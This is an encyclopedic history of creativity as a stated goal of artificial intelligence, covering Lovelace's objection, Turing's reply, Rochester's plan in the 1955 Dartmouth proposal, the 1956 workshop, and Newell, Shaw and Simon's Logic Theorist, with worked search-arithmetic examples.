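# Creativity as a goal of artificial intelligence, from the 1956 Dartmouth project to the testing of language models

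## Terms, and ideas about creative machines before 1955

Creativity is one of the oldest stated goals of artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make machines do things that people would call intelligent if a person did them. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon gave the field its name in a proposal of August 31, 1955, for a summer research project at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. The last of the seven problems they listed was "Randomness and Creativity". Both the idea of a creative machine and doubt about it go back at least to 1843. People still ask whether anyone has turned the goal into something measurable and whether a machine must be creative to be generally intelligent.

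### The main terms

In psychology, creativity usually means the ability to produce things that are both new and valuable for their purpose. *Creativity in AI* (Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on creative machines, traces this "standard definition" back to 1953. Novelty is how uncommon a product is, and quality is how well it serves its purpose. A page of letters that a machine picks at random is almost certainly new, but by this definition it isn't creative, because it is worthless as a poem. Long division gives the right answer every time, but using it isn't creative either, because the method is centuries old.

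Some theorists would drop quality from the standard definition, because judgments of it shift (Bach and Van Gogh won full recognition only long after they died) and because in the visual arts being first is sometimes the whole value of a work. Others think the definition's two conditions are too few. Ismayilzada and colleagues retell two examples from the philosopher Berys Gaut. Movements of the earth's crust produce diamonds, which are valuable and sometimes original, yet nobody calls the crust creative. A person who knocks over paints in a studio may accidentally make a beautiful and original picture, and that does not seem creative either. On this view a creative act needs a maker with intentions. If that is right, a program's output alone cannot establish that the program is creative, and the question becomes whether programs intend anything. The standard definition concerns only the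 product, so a judge can score a poem or a proof without first settling what went on inside its maker. The philosopher Margaret Boden added surprise as a third condition, which brings the definition close to the US Patent Office's requirement that an invention be new, useful and non-obvious.

Psychologists also distinguish between divergent and convergent thinking. Divergent thinking produces many different answers to an open question, such as what one could do with a brick. Convergent thinking finds the one answer that fits several conditions, such as the word that goes with "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", which is "cheese". In computing, search means solving a problem by generating possible answers and testing them, like trying every key on a ring.

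Since about 2020 the debate has mostly concerned large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a huge number of adjustable values. Engineers train it on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Researchers compare such models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. General intelligence is ability that carries over to many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones.

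### Lovelace's objection

In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage planned the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that would take its instructions from punched cards. He never completed it. The fullest early description is *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*, an article by the Italian military engineer Luigi Menabrea, published in English in 1843 with long notes by its translator, Ada Lovelace. In the last of them, Note G, Lovelace warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the machine. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It could follow a mathematical analysis but not anticipate mathematical truths. Researchers much later named tests of machine creativity after her, and arguments that machines cannot create still usually start from her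 remark about originating.

Lovelace's own position was less absolute than the quotation suggests. She expected people first to overrate the engine and then, in reaction, to underrate it. In Note A she wrote that the engine might compose "elaborate and scientific pieces of music" of any length or complexity if someone could express the relations between pitched sounds in a form it could operate on. She also thought that if people knew the series of operations, the engine could calculate values that nobody had ever worked out, including some that human calculators could not reach.

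Lovelace also described something like a machine for producing novelty alone. One could invent laws for series "in an arbitrary manner", set the engine to work on them, and get numbers that nobody would otherwise have thought of obtaining. She expected little practical use from this and considered it "a kind of philosophical amusement". By the standard definition of creativity, such results would be novel but have hardly any quality. On her account, the engine had no part in deciding which operations were worth carrying out.

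### Turing's reply

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out much of the theory behind the modern computer, answered Ada Lovelace in the journal *Mind* in October 1950. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test he called the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Players do not have to write poetry. In one of Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the answer begins "Count me out on this one." A machine could presumably pass while declining every creative task, as long as people decline them too.

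"Lady Lovelace's Objection" is the sixth of the nine objections that Turing considered. He first agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had reported the evidence available to her but had not shown that a machine could never originate anything. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other machine that works in separate steps. If some such machine could originate things, a large enough Analytical Engine could have done so too. This argument leaves open whether any such machine exists.

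Turing then considered two sharper versions of the objection. The first is that a machine can never do anything "really new". He asked who could be certain that his own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching, or come from following well-known general principles. This is a good reply to anyone who demands newness out of nothing, since people would fail that demand too. The second version is that a machine can never take us by surprise. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency", Turing replied, largely because he did not calculate carefully enough what to expect of them. (Ismayilzada and colleagues wrongly credit him with the claim that machines can never surprise us, which he was attacking.) He expected critics to respond that the creative act lies in the person who is surprised, and he answered that being surprised takes just as much of a creative act when the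 cause is a man or a book.

Turing's reply about surprise is weaker than its reputation. In his example, he is surprised because he wrongly assumed that the voltage was the same in two places, and a broken wire could surprise him in the same way. Such surprise depends on the observer's expectations and is not evidence of quality. His explanation of why people find the objection convincing is better. He says they assume that anyone who has a fact in mind has all its consequences in mind at once, and so they see no merit in "the mere working out of consequences from data and general principles". Since nobody thinks this way, a machine that only works out consequences can still arrive at things its makers did not know.

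Turing made his stronger case at the end of the paper, where he proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it. He expected that its teacher would "often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". In ordinary computation, by contrast, the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Given this difference, Turing found it strange to think that a machine only does what we order. He added in a footnote that Lovelace's sentence does not contain the word "only". He supposed that intelligent behavior is "a departure from the completely disciplined behaviour involved in computation", though a slight one that does not lead to random behavior or pointless loops.

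Turing wrote that "it is probably wise to include a random element in a learning machine", and he illustrated why with the search for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can start at 51 and work upward, or draw numbers at random until one fits. Random drawing requires no record of the numbers already tried, but it may repeat some of them. Working upward may begin with a long stretch that contains no solutions.

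The orderly method is faster for this puzzle. The only solution is 81, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9 × 9 = 81, and a person who starts at 51 reaches it on the 31st try. Drawing at random from the 149 candidates, with repeats allowed, takes 149 tries on average. In general, if a fraction *p* of the candidates are solutions, random drawing takes an average of 1/*p* tries, wherever the solutions lie. If one candidate in ten is a solution, random drawing takes ten tries on average, while an orderly search may first have to go through a long run of candidates that fail. Turing's argument therefore depends on his further claim that learning is a search for behavior that will satisfy the teacher, and that very many behaviors probably would.

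Turing compared designing the child machine to evolution, with changes to the machine as the mutations and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness "can probably think of the kind of mutation which will improve it". This is an early form of guided randomness, in which knowledge of what is likely to work limits or weights chance variation. Turing made a related point about logic, where the rules permit a very large number of steps at each stage of a proof, and the choice among them separates "a brilliant and a footling reasoner", although both reason soundly.

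Turing also illustrated Lovelace's objection with a comparison. A person "injects" an idea into a machine, which responds briefly and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. He thought most human minds were not much better, producing on average less than one idea for each idea put to them. A few minds produce a whole theory, much as a nuclear pile above a critical size turns one neutron into a growing chain reaction. He asked whether a machine could be made to do the same, and admitted that the comparison was not an argument.

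### Guilford and the missing measure

In 1950 psychologists had no agreed way to measure creativity in people, which would have helped in making it a goal for machines. That year J. P. Guilford devoted his presidential address to the American Psychological Association to creativity, and called its neglect by psychologists and educators "appalling", as Dacey and Madaus (1969) recall in *Creativity*. The obituary *J. P. Guilford 1897-1987* records that by the end of the Second World War he and his collaborators had identified and measured about 25 separate mental abilities, and that their selection tests had cut the failure rate in American pilot training to a third of its earlier level. Guilford, an expert on ability tests, had noticed that the usual intelligence tests did not measure creativity at all.

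Guilford also doubted that a high IQ could explain creativity. He held that intelligence consists of many abilities, so a test score cannot rank people on a single scale, according to New World Encyclopedia's *J. P. Guilford*. The lack of correlation between education and creativity also worried him, according to a biographical chapter, *J.P. Guilford* (2022). The US Office of Naval Research later funded his study of aptitudes for 20 years.

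This work led to the distinction between divergent and convergent thinking, which Guilford set out in 1956, and to the test that asks for unusual uses of an ordinary object. Scorers assess how many relevant uses a person gives (fluency), how many categories they fall into (flexibility), how rare they are (originality) and how much detail they contain (elaboration). Novelty has its own score, but quality is mostly used to decide whether an answer counts. An answer has to be relevant and meaningful, but a brilliant use for a brick scores no higher than a passable one that is equally rare and detailed.

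After two decades of such studies, the psychologist Michael Wallach concluded that fluency of ideas and intelligence are distinguishable in the data. That supports Guilford's doubt about IQ, but it does not show that fluency is creativity. Psychologists had no common theory with which to establish the validity of the tests, meaning whether they measured what their makers said they measured. *Problems in the Assessment of Creativity*, an older text that the University of Connecticut put online in 2024, gives the lack of a "single, widely-accepted theory of creativity" as the first obstacle to a sound test. The psychologist Sarnoff Mednick had a theory that led directly to a test, but many researchers did not find the theory attractive. Definitions of creativity multiplied, and Ismayilzada and colleagues cite a count from 2000 of more than 100.

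### Chance in the first programs

Programmers began work without a definition of creativity. *AI Turns Fifty* (Cordeschi, 2007), a history of the years before Dartmouth, begins with Shannon's 1950 article on computer chess. Shannon thought that problems of this kind called for search, or "considerable trial and error", instead of a fixed calculation, and that their solutions had "a continuous range of 'quality'" instead of being simply right or wrong.

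Two years later Anthony Oettinger, at Cambridge, described a program that used a random element. It ran on EDSAC, one of the earliest modern computers, and simulated a child on a shopping trip. When Oettinger requested an article, the program visited shops at random until it found one that stocked it, and stored the location in memory. It also stored where it had come across other goods on the way, so that it could later go straight to those as well. Oettinger called this feature "curiosity". Maurice Wilkes, whose group had built EDSAC, warned that psychological words for what programs do might be only metaphors. The warning fits this case, because Oettinger had set up the shops and their stock himself, so nothing the program found there could be new to him.

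Cordeschi reports that participants in a March 1955 symposium on machines that simulate the human brain discussed creativity in computers on the basis of the logician Kurt Gödel's undecidability results. Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor refute. One might conclude that a machine bound to fixed rules must miss truths that a mathematician can see. Rochester sat on the panel and Minsky joined the discussion. Five months later, both signed the Dartmouth proposal.

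## What the Dartmouth proposal said about randomness and creativity, 1955 to 1956

The four founders sent their proposal to the Rockefeller Foundation at the beginning of September 1955. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, asked for $13,500 so that about ten people could spend two months at the college the following summer. They would work from the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The founders listed seven aspects of the problem:

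1. Automatic computers. The founders thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of the machines, more than any lack of speed or memory.
2. How to program a computer to use a language.
3. Neuron nets, meaning how to arrange simulated nerve cells so that they form concepts.
4. The theory of the size of a calculation, which would allow people to measure how efficient a method is.
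5. Self-improvement by machines.
6. Abstractions, and how a machine could form them from sensory and other data.
7. Randomness and creativity.

### The seventh problem

The Dartmouth proposal discusses creativity in three sentences. It conjectures that some randomness separates creative thinking from "unimaginative competent thinking". Intuition must guide the randomness for it to be efficient, and an educated guess or a hunch includes "controlled randomness in otherwise orderly thinking". On this view, a creative thinker reasons as a competent one does, but sometimes departs from that reasoning in a direction partly guided by intuition.

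The founders called their idea about randomness and creativity "a fairly attractive and yet clearly incomplete conjecture". *Ethics through the Facets of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which treats the seven problems as the axes of the new field, describes the seventh as based on the assumption that controlled random variables could simulate creativity. That description omits the founders' caveat.

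The proposal mainly lacks an account of intuition. Randomness can explain novelty, but quality has to come from the intuition that guides it, and the founders did not explain how intuition works or how a programmer might supply it. They also gave no way to recognize a successful guess. They came closest in their fourth problem, where they called a problem well defined if a machine can test whether a proposed answer is valid. A program can check every step of a proof in formal logic, but there is no such test for a sonnet.

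The founders listed creativity as a feature of intelligence but left open whether a machine could be intelligent without it. Their phrase "unimaginative competent thinking" implies that thinking can be competent without creativity. They made a stronger claim about self-improvement, which they thought "a truly intelligent machine" would probably carry out.

### Rochester's explanation of originality

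Each founder also wrote a statement of what he planned to study. When *AI Magazine* reprinted McCarthy and colleagues' proposal in 2006, it left out these statements to save space, so readers of that version see only the proposal's three sentences on creativity. The full typescript includes Nathaniel Rochester's "Originality in Machine Performance", which is longer than the other three statements combined. Rochester was an engineer who managed information research at IBM in Poughkeepsie, New York. He was the architect of the IBM 701 computer and wrote the first symbolic assembly program, which lets programmers write instructions with names instead of numbers, according to an IBM biography reproduced by Modha (2006), in *Nathaniel Rochester III (1919-2001)*.

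Rochester had worked on originality on and off for about five years. He began by complaining that programmers give a machine a rule for every situation, and the machine follows the rules slavishly, without originality or common sense. He wrote that this sometimes makes solving a problem very laborious, when a little intuition or a few reasonable guesses would lead directly to the solution.

To explain what the machine lacked, Rochester used an idea from the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who had suggested in 1943 that thinking consists of building "little engines" in the brain that simulate parts of the world. For example, someone who wants to move a sofa into the next room looks at the sofa and the doorway and forms an idea of each. These ideas, together with habits and drives, supply a goal, a possible action (turning the sofa on its end) and the engine that fits the situation. The engine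 predicts what the action would do, and if the prediction matches the goal, the person goes ahead.

The method works when a person's culture has already given them the solution. Rochester compared such a person to a computer whose program contains rules for the case. More complicated rules might test several possible actions, or allow for an opponent's replies, as in tic-tac-toe. In the terms of the seventh problem, all of this is still competent rather than creative thinking.

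Rochester then considered a problem that nobody in the culture has solved, such as an open question in science, where every reasonable action fails. He concluded that a person working on it has rules for the problem, but that they are "slightly wrong", so following them more carefully won't help. The person has to do something that the culture's accumulated wisdom would judge unreasonable or unexpected.

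Trying things at random would produce such behavior, but there are usually too many possible actions, and only a tiny fraction are acceptable. So the person needs a hunch, which Rochester described as "something unexpected but not altogether reasonable". He thought fairly new problems might need only a little randomness, while problems that had long gone unsolved might need "a really bizarre deviation from traditional methods".

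In Craik's terms, the engine gives wrong predictions, and the person modifies it until a version works. The variation therefore changes the person's model of the world, which leads to new actions. Rochester thought a child must get past a problem beyond its experience in a similar way, so his explanation covers ideas that are new only to the person who has them as well as ideas that are new to history.

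### A worked example

Rochester gave no numbers, but an invented example shows how much the guidance matters. Suppose a solution consists of six choices with ten options each, which makes 10⁶ = 1,000,000 combinations. Only one combination works, and it differs from the standard answer in exactly two choices.

Blind guessing, with repeats allowed, takes 1,000,000 tries on average. Keeping the standard answer and changing two choices at random is much better. There are 15 ways to pick two choices out of six, and each of the two has nine other options, so there are 15 × 9 × 9 = 1,215 candidates. Drawing from these at random takes 1,215 tries on average. A correct hunch that the fault lies among three particular choices leaves only three possible pairs, so there are 3 × 9 × 9 = 243 candidates.

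Both reductions come entirely from knowledge. The first depends on knowing that the standard answer is nearly right, and the second on suspecting where it is wrong. As in Turing's number puzzle, random guessing is slower here than an orderly search, which takes only 608 tries on average to find the answer among the 1,215 candidates.

A hunch can also be wrong. Suppose a searcher tries the 243 favored candidates first and then, if necessary, the other 972. The search takes 122 tries on average if the hunch is right and about 730 if it is wrong, compared with 608 without a hunch. The hunch therefore saves time on average if it is right more than one time in five. Three choices picked blindly out of six include both faulty ones exactly that often, so any hunch more reliable than a blind pick saves time on average.

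The same arithmetic shows why Rochester's bizarre deviations require so much searching. If the standard answer is wrong in only one choice, there are 54 candidates. If it is wrong in three, there are 14,580. If it is wrong in all six, there are 531,441, more than half of all the combinations, so the standard answer is almost no help. The example assumes that the searcher knows how many choices are wrong, which a scientist facing an open question would not know.

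### Reasons for using chance

Rochester thought the nearest practical approach so far was an extension of the Monte Carlo method, which uses random trials to estimate something that is hard to calculate. For example, one can estimate how often a solitaire game can be won by dealing a few thousand games and counting the wins. Rochester had in mind problems with so many possible factors that a mathematician cannot tell which to ignore, where a few thousand random experiments on the machine give a rough answer. The extension is to use the results to decide which factors to neglect, making the problem simple enough for an approximate analytical solution. The random experiments guide the simplification, but the solution comes from ordinary mathematics. Rochester did not say that the machine would decide what to neglect.

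Rochester also questioned his own idea, asking why one should not try the possibilities in order, starting with those that are most likely given present knowledge. He answered separately for scientists, for a growing individual and for a machine.

He argued that scientists need chance because one scientist might not solve a problem in a lifetime, so many must work on it at once. If they all worked systematically, they would need "impossibly detailed communication" to avoid doing the same work. In the example, 100 scientists who follow the same order all begin with the same candidate. If each instead picks one of the 1,215 candidates at random, they try about 96 different ones, and the chance that someone succeeds in this first round rises from about 0.08% to 7.9%. Perfect coordination would raise it only to 8.2%, so the scientists lose very little by not talking. The argument is good where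 communication is difficult, but it hardly applies to a single computer that keeps its own list of the candidates it has tried.

Rochester used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, to explain in a single sentence why people who grow up in competition with others might acquire a habit of unpredictability. His argument relied on mixed strategies, which are rules for choosing among actions by chance, with a fixed probability for each. A good player of rock, paper, scissors uses one, since an opponent could exploit any pattern. But being unpredictable does not help to solve a problem in physics, because there is no opponent.

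Rochester thought a machine would probably need randomness "to overcome the shortsightedness and prejudices of the programmer". Suppose the programmer in the example feels sure that the first of the six choices is right. That leaves ten pairs and 810 candidates. If the first choice is one of the faulty ones, a program that searches only those 810 will never succeed. A program that spends one try in ten on a random pick from all 1,215 will succeed after about 12,150 tries on average.

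This is the most interesting of Rochester's reasons because it partly answers Lovelace. A program that makes random choices could find an answer that its programmer had ruled out. The programmer still decides what the program can choose from, however, so it cannot find the right answer if that lies outside the range. Turing, by contrast, had recommended a random element mainly to make searching easier. Rochester conceded that the need for randomness "has clearly not been proven", though he believed there was much evidence in its favor.

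### Putting randomness into a machine

Rochester warned against adding chance without foresight. He gave the example of a computer that, once in every 10,000 steps, generated a random number and executed it as an instruction. He expected chaos, and after a while the machine would probably try something forbidden or execute an instruction to stop, ending the experiment. Each step of a program relies on what earlier steps have left in memory, so a random instruction is far more likely to ruin the calculation than to improve it.

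He thought the brain must handle chance differently, and he took the way it fails as a clue. A faulty computer usually produces something quite unreasonable. An error is as likely to strike the most significant digit of a number as the least, so 8,274 may become 3,274 as easily as 8,273. A control error can make the machine execute the wrong instruction or operate the wrong device. People who are half asleep, slightly drunk or feverish make mistakes in speech, but what they say almost makes sense.

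Rochester wondered whether a slight error in reasoning might introduce randomness "in just the right way". He suggested that the mechanism that keeps speech and action in order might also guide the random factor. The proposal gives no other explanation of where the guidance might come from. On this account, a hunch is a small error in a system built so that small errors lead to nearby, almost sensible results. Rochester qualified the idea with "perhaps" and had no experiment to support it.

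Nathaniel Rochester saw two reasonable approaches. One was to find out how the brain produces original ideas and copy that. The other was to choose a class of real problems that require originality and try to write a program that solves them. He expected either to succeed eventually, but did not know which would be quicker, or "how many years or generations it would take". He had mostly taken the first approach, because he already knew computers and programming well and wanted to master the rest of the relevant science.

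That work tested a theory of the psychologist Donald Hebb, who held that nerve cells that are repeatedly active together strengthen their connections and form groups called cell assemblies. Rochester's team simulated nets of such cells on IBM computers. Cordeschi recounts that no cell assemblies formed in the first simulation. The team then tried a revised theory from Hebb's student Peter Milner, using 63 simulated cells, each connected to about eight others. By September 1956, Rochester, Holland and colleagues had reported in *Tests on a cell assembly theory of the action of the brain* that cell assemblies had formed in an unorganized net, although they did "not yet act just as the theory requires".

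One purpose of Rochester's nerve-net simulations was to see whether they offered a suitable way to introduce randomness. Even if they had succeeded completely, they would have been a long way from originality. Rochester reported in the proposal that there were "too many unknown links" between the activity of nerve cells and the solving of problems. The work had taught him something about nets but had not given him a way to solve problems that require originality. He therefore planned to write a program for some limited class of such problems instead. He did not name the class, and said it was too early to know how he would define the problem by the next summer.

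### What the other founders planned

None of the other three planned to study creativity as such, but Minsky also hoped for behavior that people would call imaginative. He started from a machine that learns by trial and error, varying its responses internally and receiving a signal for success or failure. In a complicated environment, such a machine improves only by "painfully slow steps". He wanted it to form abstractions about what it sensed and what its own actions changed, and to connect the two. The machine would then tend to build an abstract model of its surroundings. Given a problem, it could explore solutions inside the model before trying anything in the real environment. Minsky wrote that its actions would look clever and that people would have to regard its behavior as "rather 'imaginative'".

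Rochester and Minsky both relied on an internal model, but for different purposes. Minsky's machine uses a roughly correct model to reduce the number of outside experiments. In the example of the six choices, it could work through the 1,215 candidates internally and then produce the one that works, so an onlooker would see a single brilliant attempt. Rochester's method is meant for unsolved problems where the model itself is wrong and has to change, because actions that succeed in rehearsal keep failing in practice.

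Shannon named "proving theorems, writing music, or playing chess" as the advanced activities people usually have in mind when they discuss mechanized intelligence. He proposed to start with simple surroundings that are indifferent to the machine, not hostile, and to work up to those activities in easy stages. His other topic was how to compute reliably with unreliable parts. There, chance is noise that a designer has to overcome, whereas Rochester wanted to use some of it.

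McCarthy planned to study how language relates to intelligence. He thought that trial and error had to work at a more abstract level than the senses and muscles, where it often means forming conjectures and testing them. He believed that English, if fully formulated, would have rules of conjecture as well as rules of proof, while existing logical languages lacked rules of conjecture. His plan therefore also included a way to produce new ideas, but by rules rather than chance.

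### The summer of 1956

By the time the project began, creativity was no longer part of its announced focus. On May 26, 1956, McCarthy told the Rockefeller Foundation that the group would concentrate on programming a computer "to form concepts and to form generalizations", though he added that this might change. Grace Solomonoff quotes the letter in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, a history that draws on the notes of several participants, above all those of her late husband, Ray. He worked on machines that learn by induction and wrote down mainly what interested him, but no fuller record of the discussions is known.

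The foundation gave about half of the money requested. The workshop ran from about June 18 to August 17. Rauner Library (2026), in *The birth of "A.I."*, describes it as a series of talks and meetings with changing participants. Three to about eight people came to each daily session, and only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout. Rochester, the one founder with a plan for research on originality, missed much of the summer. He had intended to come for four weeks, but he was busy with the new IBM 704 computer and sent his student Trenchard More in his place for three weeks.

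Some discussions did touch on the subject. On July 23 the British cybernetician Ross Ashby talked about his homeostat, an electromechanical device with four connected units. If a unit's needle swung too far, the device changed its own connections and searched again for a stable state. The listeners noted that the homeostat kept no memory of earlier solutions and that its solving time rose exponentially with the number of units. Blind search also slows exponentially in the example of the six choices, where each further choice multiplies the combinations by ten.

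According to Ray Solomonoff's notes, Ashby was fascinated that "a table of random numbers can give one all one wants", which leaves selection as the only problem. A long enough table of random digits contains the right combination for the six choices, along with every wrong one. If Ashby was right, producing something new is easy, and the whole difficulty is picking out what is good. McCarthy agreed that the real problem was search and how to speed it up. Both therefore concentrated on selection, the part of the seventh problem that the founders had left to intuition.

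Ashby also remarked that a simple machine seems extraordinary when an observer cannot see part of its mechanism. His remark is a reason for caution about Minsky's imaginative machine, whose attempts look clever because the observer does not see the failed ones inside the machine.

Two days later the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch discussed Turing machines, abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape. He said that a Turing machine with a random element in its control unit is the same as one with a random tape. A designer can therefore leave randomness out of the machine itself and put a list of coin tosses on its tape. By this reasoning, randomness needs no special mechanism, and anything creative in the result must come from how the program uses the tosses.

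Ray Solomonoff's *An Inductive Inference Machine* (1956), which circulated at Dartmouth in August, probably came closer than any other work there to a worked-out method for producing useful novelty. It describes a machine that learns from solved problems. The machine examines small grids of symbols that contain correct arithmetic and looks for patterns that predict missing symbols. It might find, for example, that whenever a 1 stands next to an equals sign, another 1 stands below it. It makes new patterns by rearranging and combining those that have worked before. It then tests the new patterns, keeps the useful ones and builds further patterns from them.

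Solomonoff called the combining of old methods into new ones "the critical problem in all problem solving and induction". His machine precisely measured a pattern's quality by how well it predicted, and it used past success to guide new combinations, without using chance. The design suggests that a machine could have the guidance described in the proposal's seventh problem without the randomness. The simplified machine existed only on paper, could learn only the most elementary arithmetic operations, and handled only problems with exactly one correct answer. When Solomonoff presented the idea on July 10, McCarthy worried about how long some of the searches would take.

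On August 7 McCarthy asked the others whether they would take up chess as a common project. Minsky strongly opposed it and wanted more interest in his own approach, which used geometry. Rochester was lukewarm and preferred having a machine solve problems from William Feller's textbook on probability. Grace Solomonoff (2026), in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, sums up the participants' attitude as "Let's do MY proposal!" The group never agreed on a project, and nobody recorded a proposal from anyone, even Rochester, to work on originality.

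The surviving papers give the same impression. *Directory of Box A*, a catalogue of documents that Ray Solomonoff kept, lists work on deductive logic, geometry, cell assemblies, the speed of Turing machines, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's theorem-proving program. Apart from the proposal itself, no title refers to creativity, originality or randomness. One person's collection may be incomplete, but McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, also recalled "no real joint work" and no final report, though he did not consult documents.

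Creativity was one of the seven problems in the proposal and the whole of one founder's research plan. The other founders hoped that machines would eventually do things people call creative, but they expected to get there through abstraction, language or simpler tasks. During the summer project, creativity came up mainly in discussions of search. Grace Solomonoff writes that randomness and creativity would not be part of artificial intelligence "for many years".

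Rochester did not carry out his plan as he had described it. He took up Minsky's suggestion that a machine could prove geometry theorems by using a diagram to guide its reasoning. Herbert Gelernter began working on the idea at IBM in September 1956, and by 1959 he had a program that proved theorems this way.

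## Programs that proved, composed and discovered, 1956 to 1995

Newell and Simon brought a theorem-proving program to the Dartmouth workshop. With J. C. Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation, they used it as the basis for a theory that creative thinking is ordinary problem solving by search, with almost no role for chance. Other researchers built programs around chance. Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson screened random notes to compose a string quartet, and Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell wrote a program that solves analogies by making weighted random choices. In the 1970s and 1980s several programs rediscovered known mathematics and science, and critics asked how much of each discovery belonged to the programmer.

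### The Logic Theorist

The Logic Theorist was a program that found proofs in elementary symbolic logic. Newell, Shaw and Simon simulated it by hand in December 1955 and had it running on a computer in the summer of 1956, according to Simon's memoir *Allen Newell* (1997). They took its problems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic.

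Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist proved some theorems in a few minutes by using heuristics, rules of thumb that usually shorten a search but do not guarantee success. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), they estimated that their best exhaustive method, which tries every sequence of steps the rules of logic allow, would need hundreds or even thousands of years to prove the same theorems. Newell had learned about heuristics at Stanford from the mathematician George Polya, who studied how people make mathematical discoveries.

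The most important heuristic is to work backward from the theorem. Suppose the program has to prove "p implies p" and already has the axiom "(p or p) implies p" and the theorem "p implies (p or p)".

1. It looks for a known theorem that would become "p implies p" if other expressions replaced its letters. It finds none.
2. It looks for a known theorem of the form "A implies (p implies p)", because a proof of A would then finish the job. It finds one in which A is simply p. But p on its own is not a theorem, so this path leads nowhere.
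3. It looks for a known theorem that begins with p, and finds "p implies (p or p)". It now needs only "(p or p) implies p", which is the axiom, so the proof is complete.

Another heuristic compares rough descriptions of expressions, such as how many different letters they contain. The program tries substitutions only in theorems whose description resembles that of its goal, about one in ten of the theorems on its list.

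In the main experiment, Newell and colleagues gave the program the first 52 theorems of the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, in the book's order. It proved 38 of them. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, and a few took between 15 and 45 minutes. The program stored each theorem it proved and could use it in later proofs.

The program proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds when it had all the earlier theorems. It failed with only the axioms, but succeeded in 15 minutes when the experimenters added one earlier theorem as a hint. Some of its success therefore came from Whitehead and Russell, who had arranged their theorems so that earlier ones helped prove later ones. Having more theorems could also slow the program down. Theorem 2.48 took about 45 minutes with all the earlier theorems, because they led to many dead ends, but only about 15 minutes with the axioms and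 a single theorem.

The Logic Theorist made no random choices, so the program and the problem together determined everything it did. Its makers still could not predict its behavior in detail without working through the program by hand. This fits Turing's answer to Lovelace, that knowing a set of rules does not mean knowing all their consequences.

Anyone can check a proof, so no one disputed the quality of the Logic Theorist's results. Their novelty was harder to establish, because logicians had known the theorems for more than 40 years. The best evidence of novelty is one proof that was more elegant than Whitehead and Russell's, according to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a short article about the results and listed the program as a coauthor, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected the article.

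### Creative thinking as problem solving

In the spring of 1958, six scientists met at the University of Colorado for a three-day symposium on creative thinking, whose papers appeared in Gruber's collection *Contemporary approaches to creative thinking* (1962). Newell, Shaw and Simon's contribution, which RAND also issued as *The Processes of Creative Thinking* (1959), concluded that creative thinking needs no theory of its own, because it is a special kind of problem solving. They called problem solving creative to the extent that it meets one or more of four conditions, which Liu (1996) lists in a paper on creativity in design:

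- The product is new and valuable, either for the thinker or for the culture.
- The thinking is unconventional, in that the thinker has to change or reject ideas accepted earlier.
- The thinking takes strong motivation and persistence, over a long time or at high intensity.
- The problem was vague at first, so part of the task was to formulate it.

Only the first condition concerns the product, and it is the standard definition of creativity. It counts novelty for the thinker as well as for the culture, which anticipated Boden's later distinction between ideas new to their maker and ideas new to history. The other conditions describe how people work on hard problems, and they fit the Logic Theorist poorly. A computer persists without effort, and the program never rejected an accepted idea and received every problem in exact notation. According to Liu, Simon and his colleagues admitted that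 the programmers supplied the problems, but added that the program had some power to choose its own, since in working backward it proposed new statements and tried to prove them.

On this theory, chance explains very little of creativity. Newell and colleagues accepted that a problem solver tries things that fail, but they attributed success to the strategy for choosing what to try. A good strategy either limits the search to a small part of the possibilities or tries likely solutions early. They also argued that insight seems to arrive suddenly, without trial and error, when the trials are hidden. How much trial and error an observer sees in the Logic Theorist depends on how much of its record the computer prints. Ashby had made a similar point about hidden mechanisms at Dartmouth.

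Simon later illustrated the value of guidance in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) with a safe that has ten dials of 100 settings each, or 100¹⁰ combinations. A thief who tries them blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one at a time and needs only about 500. The clicks guide the search, a role Rochester had left to a hunch. The example shows that guidance can come from signs in the problem itself that part of an answer is right.

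Many problems provide no such signs. In the earlier example of the six choices, correcting only one of the two wrong choices still gives a wrong answer. A searcher who gets no sign of progress until both are corrected is no better off than a thief trying to open a safe that works properly. Simon's theory explains creative work well where partial success is visible, but elsewhere the search needs some other source of guidance.

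Other founders of the field agreed that creativity is not a separate faculty. In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Minsky wrote that he saw little difference between ordinary thought and highly creative thought, and advised researchers to explain how ordinary people do ordinary things before trying to explain great composers. Simon and Newell made the point with a joke when they looked back on their 1958 paper. They repeated its list of questions for a theory of problem solving but replaced "problem solver" with "magician".

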